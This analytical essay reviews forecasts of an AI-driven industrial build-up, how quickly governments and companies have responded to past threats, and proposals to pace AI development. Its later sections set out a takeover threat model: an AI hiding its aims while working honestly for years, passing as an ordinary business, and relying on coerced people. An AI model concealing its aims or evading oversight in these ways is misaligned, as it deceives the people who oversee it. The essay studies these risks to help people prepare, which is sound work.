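Published forecasts rarely estimate the delay as defined here. Some predict how fast an automated economy could grow, some predict the number of robots, and others give a date that includes the wait for sufficiently capable AI.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect growth in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with current physical technology the robots and their factories could reproduce themselves about once a year. Eventually, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

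Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure for the robot stage using government statistics. He started from 2017 tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another, along with records of the equipment and buildings they own. He then supposed that robots and computers replaced every worker, and calculated how fast the economy could make more of its own machines and buildings. It could double about once a year if it reinvested everything, or every 20 months if it reinvested half.

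That speed applies to an economy already devoted to making machines, metals and energy. Today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services, so Binder expects its total output to take several years to double the first time. In his model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while the number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

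*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates that better-chosen methods, some of them from as long ago as 1947, could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. Older factories often used more workers and less machinery for the same output, which would be an advantage if robot labour were cheap. Construction delays become more important at these speeds. Suppose the economy would grow at a rate r if every new machine worked immediately, but each takes L years to start producing. The actual growth rate g is then the solution of

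g = r × e^(−gL).

With a six-month lag, an economy that would otherwise double every year doubles about every 16 months, and one that would otherwise double every three months takes six months. The second economy is four times as productive for its size but grows only about 2.6 times as fast, because the wait for new capacity takes up more of its doubling time.

Binder counts the time to build plants and start them up, but assumes that AI and robots can already do the workers' jobs. The calculations therefore cover the building term of the formula and leave out most of the learning. Any time spent acquiring tacit knowledge would delay the first doubling or slow the early ones. Later plants could copy much of what the first had learned, so learning would probably not add the same delay to every doubling.

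Binder's answer to the economists' argument about weak links has a related gap. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This works better for carrying boxes than for polishing a lithography mirror, which a former accountant might need years of training to do.

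Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* raised a similar problem with chips. One thought that making the most advanced chips could hold back the whole expansion, because even enormous spending might not shorten the lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment such an economy needs. But a part that costs little can still be on the longest chain. Input-output tables record how much an industry spends on a component, not whether anyone else knows how to make it. Binder accepts that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger sector. A person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

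*AI 2027* gives a more specific timetable, in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027. It directs human workers through smartphones and smart glasses, in special economic zones where governments waive most rules. The workers convert existing factories, much as the United States did in the Second World War, and by the end of 2028 they are making a million robots a month. By then the robot economy could double in about a year on its own, and faster if it trades with everyone else.

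Denain and Rivière reach much lower numbers for humanoid robots. They estimate what annual production could reach three years after a hypothetical surge in demand at the end of 2027. They think 1.5 to 3 million robots a year seems clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Existing reducer factories could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, compared with the roughly 16,000 made in 2025.

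*AI 2027* forecasts a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, after one year instead of three. The two forecasts cover different ranges of robots, since *AI 2027* includes many kinds. The world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners. Denain and Rivière also assume ordinary human managers and mostly leave out robots that help build more robots, so a superintelligence might exceed their figures.

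Still, the one-year timetable in *AI 2027* leaves very little time for learning. According to Denain and Rivière, converting an American car plant takes six to ten months, which would leave two to six months for getting permission, correcting the robots' designs and expanding the supply of parts. The scenario also describes the factory designs as generations ahead of existing ones, which would normally mean more trials. The timetable is possible only if nearly everything works the first or second time, in many factories at once.

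Its writers have since revised their view of AI progress. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, estimates that AI has advanced at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. Their forecasts now assume that developers go as fast as the technology allows. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. Neither revision tests the forecast for factories, because the events it describes have not had time to happen. If superintelligence arrived in 2030 and the build-up took as long as in *AI 2027*, production would reach a million robots a month in 2031.

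In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes as a milestone an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without people. She considers this plausible within five to ten years, and in a debate with Lee she called it more likely than not within ten. She expects companies to automate factories and software at the same time, and expects AI to become much more intelligent. Lee gives the milestone less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He points to the cost of building robots, keeping them reliable and repairing them. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to at least 100 million affordable robots.

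Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, written for Epoch AI, gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. This is a forecast of when capable AI will arrive, so it isn't evidence that such an AI would then spend 20 years learning to run a factory.

| Forecast | What it measures | Figure | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | Time for robot factories to reproduce themselves | About a year | AI already does all mental work |
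| Binder | Doubling time of a fully automated economy | About a year, after a slower start | Leaves out learning the jobs |
| *AI 2027* | Robot production a year after superintelligence | A million a month | Human workers and governments cooperate |
| Denain and Rivière | Humanoid production three years after demand surges | 5 to 10 million a year is plausible | Human managers; robots don't build robots |
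| Cotra and Lee | Time from now until AI needs no people | Cotra: probably within 10 years; Lee: median of 50 | Includes the wait for capable AI |
| Erdil | Time until AI can do all remote work | Median of about 20 years from 2025 | Does not measure the physical delay |

Better evidence could narrow some of these differences. Lee would watch how many humanoid robots companies make, what they cost and how easily people can repair them. Cotra wants someone to map every step of AI production, from power stations to chip plants, and count the people each step still needs. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI could keep itself running with the help of a small group of willing or coerced people, long before robots could do every job.

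## Whether the delay leaves time to respond

A delay makes people safer only if they use it. Dennis, who called missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" for weapons programmes, wanted governments to use the extra time for diplomatic and economic pressure. Most efforts to stop weapons programmes had concentrated on materials and equipment. He suggested also looking at how a programme learns, because interrupting the learning would lengthen the delay.

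His examples also show how badly governments can misread what they see. Western intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's skill because they expected its engineers to begin where other states had left off, but the engineers were repeating methods from the 1940s. The United States committed to building an atomic bomb believing it was racing Germany, which decided at about the same time not to attempt a comparable project.

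The argument applies only partly to AI. Weapons programmes took years, so a response that took a year could still arrive in time. They also needed uranium or plutonium, which have few other uses, whereas an AI could learn many of the skills it needed from ordinary factory work. Each new nuclear state had to recreate the know-how, while an AI could copy a skill to every suitable machine it controlled. Unlike Iraq's engineers, however, AI runs on computers that people own and could in principle switch off.

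### Calculating the usable window

The usable window is the time left over once people have responded:

window = delay − (time to notice + time to decide + time to act).

Suppose people need 8 weeks to notice what is happening, 10 to decide what to do and 12 to do it, or 30 weeks in all. A delay of 26 weeks would then be four weeks too short, and a delay of 52 weeks would leave 22 weeks to spare. A learner that needed seven weeks to master a new glue would finish before anyone noticed, while one that needed 5.3 years to build and run a chip plant would leave people more than four and a half years to spare.

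Preparation can change the result as much as a longer delay can. If people had agreed beforehand what to do, they could skip the 10 weeks of deciding, and the 26-week delay would leave six weeks to spare. A partial response can also lengthen the delay. If a customer suspends a contract in week 10 and this sets the learner back eight weeks, the delay grows to 34 weeks and the full response arrives with four weeks to spare.

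How long noticing takes depends partly on luck, so a fixed eight weeks is too simple. Suppose instead that there is a 5 per cent chance each week that someone notices. Deciding and acting still take 22 weeks, so with a 26-week delay someone has to notice within the first four weeks, which has about a 19 per cent chance of happening. A 52-week delay leaves 30 weeks to notice, and the chance rises to 79 per cent. If there is something to notice, doubling the delay therefore makes a timely response about four times as likely.

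### How long responses have taken

A response within the 30 weeks in the example would be fast for a government. The table gives the time from a public sign of a problem to a formal response.

| Problem | Public sign | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | Virus genome released, January 2020 | First authorization of a fully tested vaccine, December 2020 | 326 days |
| Ozone loss | Report of the Antarctic ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol signed, September 1987 | 28 months |
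| Companion chatbots | Lawsuit over a boy's death, October 2024 | California law signed, October 2025 | 12 months |
| Pace of AI development | AI employees' open letter, July 2026 | Voluntary accord, September 2026; no law by early December | 9 weeks to the accord |

The count of 326 days for the Covid-19 vaccine comes from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. Design took very little of that time. Moderna and American government scientists had settled the sequence for their vaccine by 13 January 2020, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March. Most of the remaining months went on trials in tens of thousands of people and on preparing to manufacture the vaccines. People responding to an emergency may therefore have to wait for physical trials just as a superhuman learner would. The vaccine makers also had a head start from years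 of research on the method and on related viruses.

The 100 Days Mission, which CEPI proposed and the G7 countries endorsed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorization within 100 days of recognizing a new threat. That would save more than seven months, mostly through work done before the emergency, such as developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and keeping factories and trial networks ready. But this is a target, and it is weak evidence of how fast people would respond to a threat nobody had prepared for.

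The ozone response looks slower if counted from 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments signed the treaty 13 years later, and it came into force in January 1989. The last 28 months before the signing, after Joseph Farman and colleagues reported the ozone hole, went relatively quickly because governments had agreed on a framework for negotiations shortly before the report. They also signed before scientists had established what caused the hole.

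The response in the chatbot case can be roughly divided into noticing, deciding and acting. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot from the company Character.AI. His mother sued the company eight months later. California then took about a year to adopt Senate Bill 243, which requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. The law came into force in January 2026, 22 months after the boy's death. Character.AI moved much faster than the state, announcing new safety measures as soon as the lawsuit became public.

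Companies have also acted before governments on the pace of AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the July letter. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that on 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. On 29 September the leading companies signed an accord at the White House in which they promised to police themselves. Eleven weeks after the essay, there was still no new law. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

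Even a government with a strong motive can take years to decide. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, but according to Dennis, President Roosevelt did not give his initial approval for the bomb project until October 1941, after three scientific committees had studied the question.

If deciding took a year, as it did in California, the response in the worked example would take 72 weeks, and even a 52-week delay would be 20 weeks too short. The three older cases also all ended in a response, so a list that included warnings nobody acted on would look worse.

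### Proposals that depend on having time

In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner introduced the idea of "adaptation buffers" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A buffer is the time between when people learn what the best models can do and when almost anyone can use a model that does it. When a leading company's model first gains a dangerous ability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid, few people have access to it. Copying that ability then quickly becomes cheaper. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

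Toner would use that time to make society harder to hurt. Governments could help power and water operators improve their security, watch more closely for new diseases and stockpile protective equipment. She thinks companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of models that anyone can download, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting dangerous abilities, so that preparations start earlier. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already argued that societies need to adapt because controlling which systems exist becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

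Someone misusing AI would have to wait out the buffer and then the delay caused by tacit knowledge. Suppose a model that can give expert advice becomes widely available after 12 months, and its user needs another six months to learn the practical work. Defenders then have 18 months if they recognize the ability at the start. An AI company's own system would have the ability as soon as the company trained it, so it would not have to wait the first 12 months. Toner says that her argument does not cover AI takeover, and that she is much less confident that adapting would work in that case. She also warns that the buffer could be too short even for misuse if several threats arrived at once.

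In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that AI causes benefit or harm when people put it to use, so companies, regulators and customers have many opportunities to intervene after a new ability appears. They call for resilience, meaning institutions that can react quickly to effects nobody predicted. They also want to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early warning system that would show when agents had become capable enough to have large effects, which could help people notice sooner.

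But institutions that are slow to adopt AI may also be slow to adopt defences against it. The guide gives air traffic control as an example of how hard institutions are to reform. It still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious to everyone. An institution that slow might take years to adopt either AI or the defences. If an AI mostly dealt with faster organizations, slow adoption would not hold it back, but slow defences would still help it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the possibility of a sudden takeoff, so they did not design their proposals for a delay of a few months.

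Amodei's latest proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), would slow down AI itself through a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Without that wait, each model could immediately speed up work on its successor, leaving people less and less time to examine each one.

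Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says the postponement helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. This is some evidence that a company can make use of a few weeks, although the count doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many Anthropic would have fixed anyway.

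A waiting period delays a superhuman learner, but the learner will master a factory just as quickly once it arrives. The extra weeks therefore add to the time available to respond only if people use them to prepare.

The time gained by slowing AI development may also be short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model of how AI speeds up its own development to estimate the effect of making researchers wait before using each new AI model. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model during each wait, and that model is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that pacing might gain a year or two. The exact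 figures depend on the forecasting model, but any company with a good older AI model would lose less than the full waiting time.

Other critics think the plan is much too weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI needs six more generations of models once it starts improving itself, in which case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

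David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, makes the opposite complaint. VandeHei and Allen quote him calling the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. But according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Michael Parekh, 2026), the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Regulatory capture would be a serious problem if they covered every business that adapts a small model for its own use.

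### Whether anyone would notice

An AI acquiring practical know-how might look like an ordinary business, because it would hire experienced people, buy equipment, run trials and throw away the failures. People could then take longer to notice what it was doing than the whole delay lasts.

A factory needs land, electricity, deliveries and usually permits, and its neighbours can see it, but working out what it is for is much harder. Suppose 100,000 new industrial sites open in a year and ten of them are dangerous. A screening method that flags 99 per cent of the dangerous sites and 1 per cent of the others will flag about 1,010 sites, of which about ten are dangerous. If 20 teams each take a week to investigate one site, they will need about 50 weeks to investigate them all. More teams would shorten this, and so would knowing which few materials or machines a dangerous plan would require.

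Dependence on skilled people gives others more chances to notice what is happening. An engineer may wonder why a customer wants an unusual part, or a contractor may ask who owns the firm. The skilled people also gain bargaining power. Dennis describes an offer to sell Libya a complete nuclear weapons complex. If Libya had accepted delivery, he writes, the supplier would have held the country "hostage" for the skills needed to use it. An AI that relied on a few specialists would be in a similar position, since they could refuse to continue, demand an explanation or ask for outside inspection.

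Specialists can use that power only if they suspect something, and a person who sees one part of a project may have no reason to. People with common skills have little of it, because the AI can hire somebody else. The power also lasts only until the AI can do the specialist's job. In a firm that records its experts to train a machine, the experts have the most influence before the training is finished, which is probably when the project looks most harmless.

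A patient system is harder to deal with. It could work honestly in factories and laboratories for years, learning with its employers' permission, and do nothing alarming until it had every skill it needed. Anyone watching for suspicious purchases or secret plants would find none. In the worked example, if the first sign of trouble came in week 40 of the 52-week delay caused by tacit knowledge, people would have 12 weeks left for a response that took 22.

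Waiting would carry risks for the AI as well. AI companies replace their leading models often, so a system that put off acting might be retired before it acted. Its developers would also have longer to examine it, and other people longer to strengthen their defences. These risks would be smaller if each new model inherited the aims of the last, or if a factory owner kept an old system running because it did its job well. They matter only if people use the time to look for hidden aims, rather than taking years of good work as proof that there are none.

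Competition may use up the time instead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Parekh reports Amodei's view that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A company that stopped for a 30-week response could therefore lose its whole lead over its American rivals, and perhaps its lead over China too. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but his company adopted 14. The Straits Times attributes the difference to this kind of pressure, including from investors.

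Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that by racing to set a good example, the company encourages others to race too. Amodei answers that only a law can ensure everyone complies. Until there is one, each company has to decide how much of its lead to give up without knowing whether its rivals will do the same, and it may misjudge them as badly as the United States misjudged Germany.
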